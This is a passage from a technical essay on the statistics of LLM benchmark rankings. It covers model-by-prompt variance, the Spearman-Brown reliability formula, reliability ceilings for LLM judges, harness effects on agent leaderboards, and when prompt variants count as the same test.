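The model can be tested on the curves that show agreement rising with the number of prompts. If every ranking uses the same examples, only the prompts change between rankings, and the error should be inversely proportional to P. Reliability then follows the Spearman-Brown formula, which, as *Power Contours* explains, psychologists use to predict how a test's reliability increases with more items. If r₁ is the reliability with one prompt, the reliability with P prompts is

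r = P × r₁ / (1 + (P − 1) × r₁)

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues published the values needed for this calculation but did not make it themselves. On FinQA, W was 0.35 for 30 rankings with one prompt each, which corresponds to a mean rank correlation of 0.33. For 11 prompts, the formula gives a correlation of 0.84, which converts back to a W of 0.85. The same steps for NumericNLG start from a correlation of 0.27.

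| Dataset | W with one prompt | Predicted W with 11 prompts | Reported W with 11 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| NumericNLG | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The prediction is somewhat too low for FinQA and far too high for NumericNLG. The two datasets had almost the same W with one prompt but very different values after prompts were added, so W with one prompt poorly predicted how many prompts a dataset needed.

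Overlap between the draws may explain part of the FinQA result. If the researchers drew prompts without replacement, the prediction rises from 0.85 to 0.89. The rest of the gap could come from the oddly low starting W, since a starting value of 0.47 would have led to 0.93.

Overlap makes the NumericNLG prediction worse, raising it to 0.85. A better explanation for NumericNLG is that the formula describes scores, while W describes ranks. Ten of the 14 models are nearly tied on this dataset, and the other four score clearly lower. Averaging over prompts may quickly establish that those four belong at the bottom, which accounts for most of the differences in scores. It does much less to establish the order of the other ten, which fill most of the places in the ranking.

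If the four weaker models always ranked below the other ten, but the order within each group was random, W for 30 rankings would be about 0.63. The reported 0.54 is a little lower, which fits this explanation. With eleven prompts, the rankings may therefore have separated the two groups most of the time but remained mostly inconsistent within each group. For W to be much higher, the benchmark would have to distinguish models whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point or less.

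Some models' scores also vary more with format than others', although the formula gives every model the same error. On NumericNLG, the scores of the two larger Llama models and Qwen2 changed by 0.07 between formats, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. A change of 0.07 is enough to move Llama 3.1 405B between the bottom and top groups, which may be why agreement was so low with a single prompt.

Another possibility is that the researchers drew new examples for each ranking. The A/N part of the error would then remain however many prompts they used, so agreement would level off early, as it did on NumericNLG. But agreement on FinQA would also be below the prediction, and it was above. New examples therefore cannot explain both results unless the choice of examples had very little effect on FinQA rankings.

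The variance model still shows which part of the error another prompt can reduce. Converting that reduction into a value of W also requires knowing how far apart the language models are, and the two measures differ most when models are nearly tied.

### Thirty-five versions of a question are not 35 questions

The floor A/N also affects significance tests. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, a standard test for paired scores, to check whether the differences between pairs of models were larger than chance would produce. They treated each combination of an example and a prompt as one observation, which gave 3,500 observations per dataset (2,765 for the fact-checking part of TableBench).

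Some pairs of models did not differ significantly on individual datasets. When the researchers combined the datasets, every pair differed significantly, even among the three models tied for the top overall score. But nearly all the differences were small by Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to its spread. The researchers suggest that the large sample may explain why such small differences were significant.

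The effective sample size is much smaller than 3,500. The test assumes independent observations, but the 35 versions of a question share whatever makes it hard for a particular model. If a model cannot do the calculation in a FinQA question, it will probably fail in CSV, HTML and most of the other versions, and those failures are largely the same evidence counted up to 35 times.

With the invented variances from the worked example, 3,500 independent observations, each with its own example and prompt, would have an error variance of 0.151/3,500, or 0.00004. Testing 100 examples under 35 prompts also gives 3,500 observations, but their error variance is 0.00056, about 13 times as large and the same as for about 271 independent observations. A lead of 0.02 would be more than two standard errors under the first calculation, enough to pass a 5% test, but only 0.6 under the second.

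Dependence is probably not the only reason that every pair differed. The method the researchers used to combine the datasets can give a significant result when two models differ clearly on only one dataset. For instance, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.06 on QTSumm and lost by 0.08 on TURL, so the two may differ despite their equal averages. That would show that the models have different strengths, but it would not rank one above the other.

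The bootstrap analysis avoids most of the problem because it resamples examples. Across the whole benchmark, 79% of model pairs had non-overlapping confidence intervals. Individual datasets ranged from 38% on the fact-checking part of TableBench to over 71% on WikiTQ. Requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than an ordinary significance test, so these percentages would be lower than the others anyway, but they are still the safer guide to which differences would hold on a new set of questions.

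A simple remedy is to average each example's scores over all prompts and then test the 100 averages. This ignores the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, but B/P is small with 35 prompts.

The opposite mistake is to use many examples with one prompt and calculate the uncertainty from the examples alone. With 10,000 examples and one prompt, the standard error for a model's score in the worked example would appear to be 0.004, when it is really 0.032. Adding examples makes this understatement worse, because the apparent error keeps shrinking while B stays the same. Messing found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less often as the number of comparisons grew. In two other applications, on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53%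 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

### The same floor when a language model does the scoring

The formula can also be tested with LLM judges, because different judges may favour different models, just as different prompts suit different models. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) put judges in the place of prompts and measured the variances from about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems tested were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges each scored the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three established benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it varied widely.

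With one judge and unlimited questions, the only remaining error is B, now the model-by-judge variance, so reliability cannot exceed V / (V + B). For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand put this ceiling at 0.60 for the panel of nine judges, which means B was about two-thirds as large as V, the true variance between systems. Adding questions could not raise a single judge's reliability to 0.80, a level commonly considered adequate.

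The ceiling depends heavily on the choice of judges. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge, accessed through a different provider. With only the six current judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench, from 0.79 to 0.92 on Arena-Hard and from 0.71 to 0.83 on AlpacaEval 2. Similarly, including a few clumsy prompts that nobody would use in practice would increase B and make extra prompts look more valuable than they are.

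Anand also scored MT-Bench with the benchmark's own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for some questions. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 with this version took either two judges with 30 questions or one judge with 77. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges with 30 questions or one judge with 209. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of questions, because the ceiling for one judge was 0.798. Each additional judge appears to replace more questions as the target approaches that ceiling, so the 47 questions replaced by a second judge at 0.75 would not hold for other targets.

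The comparison also gives little information about how many calls each option needs. Anand's other estimates of how many judges are needed assume that each judge scores every answer three times, while the matching estimates for questions assume that each answer is scored once. If the same holds here, two judges with 30 questions make 180 judgments per system, and one judge with 77 questions makes 77. Adding the second judge would then reduce the number of questions but increase the number of calls.

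The copy accessed through another provider adds calls without adding a different judge. Its disagreement with the original was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between distinct current judges. Using both copies would therefore average out some randomness but leave nearly all of B. Two prompts that every model responds to identically would have the same drawback.

B can also be close to zero. When Anand asked four judges to pick the better of two answers instead of giving a score, the model-by-judge variance fell to about a seventieth of the variance between systems, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This estimate comes from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its uncertainty range, 0.934, is still well above the MT-Bench ceilings for scores. Reliability was already 0.93 with 24 questions and a single judge, so adding a second judge could improve it only a little. The judges favoured whichever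 answer came first, by 8.6 percentage points on average, so Anand had to run every comparison in both orders to balance this out.

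## How much rankings depend on the prompt

Extra prompts lower ranking error most when models respond differently to the same change of prompt. If a new format lowers every model's score by five points, the order stays the same and the model-by-prompt variance, B, is zero. Studies of prompt sensitivity often emphasise how much scores change, but a benchmark maker can't tell from that alone whether a second prompt would make the ranking more reliable.

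### Lower scores with the same order

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways that leave the right answer unchanged. For example, they added typos, padded the text with quotation marks, or had another model reword the question. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models (which anyone can download) from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

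A single change to the prompt altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including cases where only two neighbours swapped places. The rank correlation with the original order is more informative because it measures how much the order changed. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94.

The table below covers six of the 15 changes. The losses and their standard deviations are calculated from the published scores of the six open-weight models. These scores are averaged over the benchmarks and come from prompts without demonstrations.

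| Change | Average loss (points) | Standard deviation of the loss across models | Average rank correlation with the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words deleted | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Typos | 8.2 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Different vocabulary | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| New lines around the text | 2.4 | 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Persona for the model to adopt | 3.7 | 5.8 | 0.82 |
| Quotation marks around the text | 11.2 | 6.6 | 0.67 |

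Typos lowered every model's score by 7.1 to 9.3 points but did not change the order of the six average scores. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3 8B's score by 16.5 points and Qwen3 4B's by only 7.2, so the 4B model went from 2.8 points behind the 8B model to 6.5 points ahead.

A prompt can lower some models' scores more than others without changing the ranking. The persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 14.8 points, far more than any other model's, but Llama was already last by a wide margin.

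Each correlation is an average over the benchmarks, with models ranked separately on each one. Models swap places more often on a single benchmark than in the overall ranking, so typos have a correlation of only 0.82 even though they didn't change the overall order. The researchers also ran each prompt only once, so some swaps may be noise that would also appear if they reran the original prompt.

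The two commercial models also kept the same order while the gap between their scores changed. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 2.7 to 10 points higher than GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) across the original questions and all 15 changes. Its order relative to Qwen3 32B was less stable, as Qwen led by 2.9 points on the original questions but trailed by 0.4 with typos.

Romanou and colleagues also report that prompt changes account for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most open-weight models, and over a quarter for the commercial ones. They calculated these shares for each model separately, so the shares include the effects of prompt changes that hurt all models equally. So even a model with a large share could keep its place in the ranking under every prompt.

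The table does allow a rough estimate of B. Each loss is a difference between two prompts, so its variance across models is about twice B. That puts B at about 0.0001 for different vocabulary and 0.002 for quotation marks. Suppose that A, the model-by-example variance, is 0.05, as in the earlier worked example. For a benchmark with one prompt, adding a second prompt with different vocabulary would then help more than doubling the examples only if there were already more than about 440 examples. For a change as disruptive as the quotation marks, the threshold would be about 23 examples. B is probably larger for a single benchmark, because averaging over six benchmarks evens out some of the differences between models.

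### Reworded instructions and reordered answers

Concern about single-prompt rankings grew with two studies from 2024. In the larger one, *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested 20 models on 39 tasks, with about 6.5 million instances in total. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite task instructions in many ways and removed the faulty versions by hand. This left about 240 wordings for each of ten tasks from LMENTRY, a set of simple language exercises, and about 175 for each of 15 tasks from BIG-bench Hard. For another 14 tasks, they used seven to twelve human-written wordings.

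The main rankings covered 16 open models on LMENTRY and the 11 largest of them on BIG-bench Hard. Each wording was tested on 100 sampled examples. Kendall's W across the wordings ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On the tasks with human-written instructions, W ranged from 0.32 to 0.91.

One LMENTRY task asks for a word without a given letter. When the instruction changed from "a word that excludes the letter" to "a word that lacks the letter", Flan-T5-XL's score rose from 0.19 to 0.81 and Flan-T5-large's fell from 0.54 to 0.12. Changing one word moved the scores of two closely related models in opposite directions and reversed their order, which is an extreme case of model-by-prompt variance.

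Wording also affected scores and rankings differently in this study. On the recommendation task in BIG-bench Hard, scores did not differ significantly between wordings, but W was only 0.63. On a logic task about three objects, the wording clearly affected scores, yet the rankings agreed better, with a W of 0.74.

The largest reversals in rankings are not typical. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written instructions, Mizrahi and colleagues found at least one pair of wordings that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. But 240 wordings form 28,680 pairs, and with so many, the worst pair will produce very different rankings even if most pairs produce fairly similar ones.

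Some of the disagreement also came from small samples. Every accuracy the paper reports for the missing-letter task is a multiple of 1/26, which suggests the task had only 26 examples, one for each letter. This task had the lowest W, 0.27. With so few examples, residual variance alone can easily move a model's score by ten points, so the low W doesn't necessarily mean that certain wordings suit certain models.

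The other study, by Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), changed the answer choices in the MMLU exam. Messing reports that minor reorderings of the choices moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard. That is the largest shift, so it doesn't show how much a typical model moved. Romanou and colleagues list the study among those that separate a model's preference for certain answer labels from its preference for certain positions.

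### Twelve models under 26 configurations

Rankings of newer models still depend on the prompt. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 3,679 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, using a crossed design with 26 configurations.

In 24 of the configurations, the model wrote an answer and a program read it. These configurations combined four answer formats with six orders of the options. The other two configurations used likelihood scoring, in which the harness calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and picks the most probable one. The table shows which model came first.

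| Answer format | Configurations | First place | Winner's accuracy | Lead (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with full stops | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 0.87–0.89 | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in all six | 0.81–0.82 | 187–240 |
| Digits | 6 | Qwen3 14B in all six | 0.60–0.63 | 91–292 |
| Letters with a longer instruction | 6 | Gemma 4 31B in four, Qwen3 14B in two | 0.74–0.75 | 7–27 |
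| Likelihood scoring | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B in one each | 0.61 | 1–3 |

Four models reached first place, but only two ever led by more than three questions. Reordering the options changed the winner only in the format where Gemma and Qwen were nearly tied. Mixtral no longer won when Parupudi left out one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

The rest of the ranking changed considerably too. Parupudi's reference configuration used plain letters, the original option order and written answers. Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and those from other configurations averaged 0.42, which means that changing the configuration reversed the order of 29% of model pairs on average. In the worst case, tau was −0.09, so slightly more than half of the pairs changed order.

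Some neighbouring models in the ranking kept their order under almost every configuration. Mixtral beat Llama 3.2 3B under all 26 configurations, and Qwen3 32B beat Qwen3 4B under 25. The first pair was 8.2 points apart in the reference ranking and the second 5.2. But Gemma 4 31B led Llama 3.3 70B by a similar margin, 4.8 points, and still scored lower under eight configurations.

In Parupudi's study, a question is stable for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26, and prompt-sensitive otherwise. Prompt-sensitive questions accounted for 95.7% of the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Parupudi concludes that questions that are stable for both neighbours don't support the leaderboard's order.

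The 95.7% is weaker evidence than it appears, because very few questions are stable by this definition. In the ten pairs with a gap, an average of only 154 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models. If the gaps were spread evenly over all questions, the sensitive questions would account for 95.8% of them, almost exactly the reported figure. One bad configuration can make most of a model's answers sensitive. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.88 under the reference configuration but 0.31 under its worst, so most of its correct answers had to count as sensitive. The reversals between configurations are better evidence that the order depends on the prompt.

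Parupudi also compared the effects of scoring method, answer format and option order. On average, the models answered 75% of the questions correctly under the reference configuration. They got 60% of the questions right under every option order, 40% under every answer format, and 31% under both likelihood scoring and scoring of the written answer. By this measure, scoring method had the largest effect, both on average and for nine of the 12 models.

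That comparison counts correct answers, but the effect on the ranking was different. Qwen's eight wins all came with written answers, so it took first place from Gemma without a change in scoring method. Likelihood scoring brought two other models to the top, including Mixtral, which was eleventh in the reference ranking.

The formats may also have affected how well the program could read the answers. The plain-letter prompt ended with an instruction to answer with the letter only, while the digit prompt ended with "Answer (1-4):". Models could write at most eight tokens, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. A model that began with an explanation could therefore run out of tokens before giving its answer and be marked wrong. The published records include the number of unreadable answers, but Parupudi did not separate them from wrong ones in the analysis.

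### When the scoring program misreads the answer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from errors of this kind. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On five of the benchmarks, they scored the answers once with a conventional automatic rule and once with an LLM judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response. They used only the judge on the sixth, SimpleQA, because it had no automatic rule.

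The conventional method scored multiple-choice benchmarks by likelihood. For NarrativeQA and MATH, it used a program that extracted the answer or measured its overlap with the correct one. The table gives the average rank correlation between model rankings under pairs of prompts, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Models | Automatic rule | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
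| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

(The paper's text gives 0.40 instead of 0.59 for NarrativeQA.)

On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts under the automatic rule, but with the judge its standard deviation across prompts was only 0.005. The four open models averaged 0.83, 0.83, 0.86 and 0.90 with the judge. Only Llama 3.1 and Ministral, less than a point apart, were close enough to swap places often. If those two came in random order and the others never moved, the average rank correlation would be 0.90. The observed average was 0.92, so the prompt had almost no effect on the order of models that differ by more than a point or two.

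The result on MATH suggests that a program may sometimes be able to replace the judge if it parses answers carefully. The program used on MATH simplified mathematical expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its rankings were as consistent as the judge's.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the rankings of the four open models still had a correlation of only 0.50 with the judge's rankings. Including the three commercial models raises this to 0.90, mainly because the commercial models are easy to tell apart from the small open ones. The higher figure would be little help to someone choosing among the four open models.

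Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 prompts and confirmed that some answers did change between right and wrong. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same verdict under every prompt, compared with 52% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues take the generally high agreement as evidence that prompts matter little, but that conclusion fits the easier benchmarks better than GPQA.

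Some of the measured effect of prompts may come from answers that are cut off or unreadable. Messing left out one MMLU prompt because it caused many answers to be cut off, and calculated that counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the error variance from 2.7% to 70%. In the main results of *Brittlebench*, typos, deleted words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate analysis that excluded questions with unreadable answers, the same changes lowered it by 2.8 points, or 2.4 when the model reasoned step by step. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, but the comparison suggests that unreadable answers caused some, but not all, of the loss.

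The same doubt applies to the older rankings. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on BIG-bench tasks, so a correct answer in the wrong format counted as an error. On LMENTRY, models based on LLaMA scored below 5% on many prompt wordings but did well on their best ones. The models may have misunderstood the low-scoring wordings or answered in a format that the scoring script rejected.

Whether a badly formatted answer should count as wrong depends on how the ranking will be used. A company whose software accepts only a single letter has good reason to penalise a model that writes a paragraph, but someone comparing models' scientific knowledge does not. For that comparison, fixing the program that reads the answers removes some of B without new model calls or labels. Adding prompts without fixing the program would only average over its mistakes.

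### Embedding models and the choice of a favourable prompt

Prompts can also change the ranking of models that don't write answers. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six small embedding models on 11 datasets, with 38 to 45 prompts for each.

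For a typical dataset, the standard deviation across prompts was 2% to 6% of a model's average score. For the three BGE models, it reached 30% to 45% on some datasets. BGE-large ranked fifth with the default prompts, but third when it used its best prompt for each dataset and the other models kept their defaults. Any of the six models could rank first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst, including BGE-small, which was last by default.

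These figures are larger than B alone would produce because the models used different prompts, so the effect of a generally good or bad prompt did not cancel out. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen describe the worst-prompt comparison as an upper bound on manipulation, and it gives little indication of how often an honestly chosen shared prompt would change the order. They report similar trends with randomly drawn prompts, but only in a chart.

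The milder case can happen on real leaderboards. The benchmark software used in the study lets developers supply their own prompts, and most of the six models had published scores above their median across the study's prompts. A developer could unintentionally produce this pattern by reporting the score from whichever prompt worked best during development.

### Agents and their harnesses

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps. Its harness presents the question, but also supplies the tools and controls what happens after each step. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at those tasks by 17 models under six harnesses, treating each harness as a different prompt.

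The model-by-harness effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For the gap between two models under a single harness, the standard deviation is 4.9 points, which gives a 95% margin of nearly ten points either way. Even if the scores of 17 models ran from 0 to 100, the average gap between neighbours would be only 6.25 points, so harness differences alone are large enough to make the order of typical neighbours uncertain. Averaging over six harnesses would shrink the margin to about four points.

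The leaderboard's own intervals, which covered only the variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs. Messing's intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs, but they included the choice of tasks as well as the choice of harness, so the harness is not the only reason the four separations disappeared.

*How good is your harness?* reports a separate analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also worked better with some models than with others, so changing the harness can change how the models rank.

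Large changes in score can leave the rankings almost intact. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.96. The audit also found that changing the harness lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model had apparently been running out of time. Terminal-Bench's developers removed eight tasks and fixed 19 for version 4.0, so the exact figures for version 2.0 may no longer apply.

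A standard deviation of 3.5 points corresponds to a B of 0.0012, close to the 0.001 in the worked example. If A is 0.05 here too, then for a benchmark with one harness and more than about 41 tasks, adding a second harness would lower ranking error more than doubling the number of tasks. If A were twice as large, the threshold would be about 82 tasks, still below the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

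## What counts as another prompt for the same test

A second prompt can improve a ranking just because every model answers every example again. If models sometimes answer the same question differently, a second answer helps even when the wording stays the same. A second prompt can also differ so much from the first that it tests another ability, and the average of the two then doesn't rank models on either one. A benchmark maker needs to rule out both problems before replacing examples with prompts.

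### Running the same prompt again

Language models usually pick each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less probable ones. At ordinary temperatures, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This variation between attempts, called prediction noise, is the random part of the residual variance, C.

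Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared prediction noise with the noise from the choice of questions and found that prediction noise was usually larger. Both measurements concern the gap between two models that answer the same questions, which decides their order. The last two columns of the table follow from the standard errors Wang reports.

| Benchmark | Questions | Models compared | Share of variance from the choice of questions | Variance removed by answering each question twice |
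|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | Typical pairs | 6–25% | 38–47% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 500 | Pairs of finished models | Typically under 20% | Typically over 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 500 | Two training runs from one starting point | About 3% | About 49% |

On HumanEval, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about four percentage points when each model answers each question once. Averaging over many answers per question lowers it to one or two points.

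Doubling the number of questions would remove 50% of the variance. On these benchmarks, a second answer to an old question therefore provides most of the variance reduction of a new question, and it needs no new label. Fifty examples with two prompts could nearly match 100 examples with one prompt even if no model did better with one prompt than the other. In that case, running one prompt twice would work just as well.

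The SWE-bench figure is an extreme case. Two versions of one model tend to solve the same problems, so the choice of problems hardly affects the gap between them. Models from different developers differ more in which problems they solve.

Temperature also affects how much of the noise comes from prediction. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than the noise from the choice of questions at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This is probably because a model that is unsure of an answer gives different answers at a high temperature but nearly always the same one at a low temperature. At the low temperature, its uncertainty therefore looks like a fixed strength or weakness on that question. Running the same prompt again can't average this out, but a small change to the prompt might change the model's answer.

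This could have happened in ToRR. Because it used greedy decoding, rerunning the same prompt would nearly always give the same answer, but changing the table layout could still have had the same effect as sampling another answer from the model.

Results from LLM judges fit this explanation. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models an original prompt and four paraphrases for each scoring task. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. When the same prompt was run five times, kappa was 0.89 near temperature zero and 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7. Across paraphrases, kappa averaged 0.40 near temperature zero (the paper's text also gives 0.24). Rewording the prompt near temperature zero therefore changed the scores about as much as random sampling did at 0.7.

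Rewording a prompt can also change scores much more than rerunning it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. Like the kappas for judges, these figures include changes that affect all models equally, so they overstate how much rewording would change a ranking.

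### Separating a second prompt from a second answer

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) separated the effect a prompt has across models from its effect on particular models. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per prompt. They counted the ideas and used an automatic system to score their originality.

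| Measure | Differences between models | Differences between prompts | Model-by-prompt variance | Variation between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Number of ideas | 51.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 33.7% |

(The 10.8% is what the other three published shares leave over.)

Differences between prompts, even the 36.4% for originality, cancel out in a ranking. A second prompt halves both remaining sources of error, while a second run of the same prompt halves only the variation between repeated answers. The second run would therefore provide about 47% of the second prompt's benefit for originality and 76% for the number of ideas.

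These percentages come from a single creative task, so they are weak evidence about a benchmark with hundreds of questions. Some of the prompts also added new content, such as a creative persona or a warning against generic ideas, which probably made the model-by-prompt variance larger than plain paraphrases would have.

A direct test would compare two designs that use the same models, examples, temperature and number of calls. In one design, each model would answer every example twice under the same prompt, and in the other, once under each of two prompts. Researchers would repeat both designs with many draws of examples and prompts, then compare how well each design's rankings agree across draws.

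To see what the test would measure, split C into its lasting quirks, Q, and its randomness, R. The ranking errors are then:

- One prompt run twice: A/N + B + Q/N + R/(2N)
- Two prompts run once each: A/N + B/2 + Q/(2N) + R/(2N)

The second design's error is smaller by B/2 + Q/(2N). In the worked example with 50 examples (A = 0.05, B = 0.001, C = 0.10), one answer under one prompt gives an error of 0.0040, and adding a second prompt lowers it to 0.0025. If C is all randomness, a second run under the same prompt lowers the error to 0.0030, two thirds of the reduction from a second prompt. If C is all quirks, a second run doesn't change the error.

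Published comparisons of new prompts and reruns for model rankings are hard to find. Kishore compared the two using simulated ratings, and new prompts did better, but that result depends on the variances put into the simulation. The data from Haase and colleagues include both, but for only one task.

Other work compares reruns with new questions. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems. It found that if running the models is the only cost, it is best to run each problem once and use any further calls on new problems. Messing's budget test also found repeated calls a poor use of money. Neither result shows whether a rerun or a new prompt is the better use of a call once the labelled examples run out.

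### When a new prompt changes the task

A prompt also doesn't count as another prompt for the same test if it changes what the benchmark measures. Averaging over prompts makes sense only if they are exchangeable, meaning that any of them could have been the benchmark's only prompt without changing what the score measures. Messing requires prompt variants to keep five things constant: the task or scoring rubric, the benchmark content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method.

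The MMLU prompt that Messing excluded failed this requirement. It lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off as a result. Accuracy under the other four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Keeping the faulty prompt and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Researchers who drop a prompt because its scores look odd may remove real model-by-prompt variance and make the ranking look more stable than it is. The reason for dropping a prompt should be visible in its text, as the missing instruction was in Messing's prompt. Kishore recommends settling the rubric first and having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting any data.

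Checking prompts by hand matters most when there are few of them. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 10% of the prompts a language model wrote for LMENTRY were faulty, as were about 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard, but they concluded that manual checking was unnecessary. That may be reasonable with about 200 prompts per task, where a few bad ones barely affect the average. If there were only two prompts and one was bad, half of every model's score would come from the bad one.

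Messing's rule also excludes some of the changes that have moved rankings most. Switching from written answers to likelihood scoring, which reduced the number of correct answers most in Parupudi's comparison, changes the scoring method. Replacing letter answer labels with digits changes the answer format, at least on a strict reading. A benchmark maker should choose one scoring method and one set of answer labels and report both, or publish a separate ranking for each setting.

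### Four borderline cases

Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question usually counts as another prompt for the same test. The options keep their text, the model still answers with a letter, and the scoring program only needs to track which letter is now correct. An option such as "both A and B" is an exception, because its meaning depends on the order.

The original order of the answer options should sometimes be avoided. Parupudi built each TruthfulQA question by listing the correct answer first, followed by three wrong ones. The first option was therefore correct for all 679 questions in the reference configuration, and a model that tended to choose the first option would have scored points without knowing the answers. Five of the six orders put the correct answer in a different position.

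Transposing a table, so that its rows become columns, keeps every cell but can change what a question means. The answer to "Which lamp costs more?" stays the same, but the answer to "Which column has the highest total?" changes. In a task like TURL's, where the model names the type of data in a column, transposing turns that column into a row, so the instruction must change too. A transposed table is another prompt for the same test only when the question identifies its data by name or someone has adjusted the wording.

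An instruction to reason step by step changes the level of reasoning, so Messing treats it as a separate part of the design. The instruction's effect on accuracy can differ widely between models. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for six models on seven benchmarks from HELM, using five prompting methods. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, asking for reasoning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 41.7% to 66.2% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 62.7% to 68.5%. The accuracy of o3 Mini, which reasons before answering even without the instruction, fell from 78.4% to 76.2%.

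The instruction told Qwen to reason before answering, which o3 Mini already did. Qwen's two scores average 54%, but that figure doesn't measure how well it performs either with or without reasoning. A company that plans to let its model reason should test every candidate with reasoning and vary the prompt's wording within that condition.

Translation is harder to judge. A French version of an arithmetic problem has the same answer, but a model with little French in its training may fail because of the language. That failure belongs in the average if the ranking is for people who will use the model in both languages, but if the ranking is meant to compare models' arithmetic for English-speaking users, the French prompt adds a different test. Some tasks don't work in translation. LMENTRY, for example, includes a task on rhyming words, and words that rhyme in English rarely rhyme when translated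 into French.

### Why ten paraphrases may count as one or two prompts

Prompts that pass the exchangeability test can still be too similar to help much. The B/P term in the error formula holds only if each prompt is drawn independently from all the prompts someone might have used. If two prompts favour the same models, the second repeats most of the first one's error.

Suppose that the model-by-prompt effects of any two prompts in a set have a correlation of ρ. Averaging over P such prompts is then as good, for this part of the error, as averaging over this many unrelated prompts:

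effective number of prompts = P / (1 + (P − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, ten prompts count as about 1.2 independent prompts, and an unlimited number would count as only 1.25. The extra calls still average out prediction noise, but running one prompt ten times would do that too.

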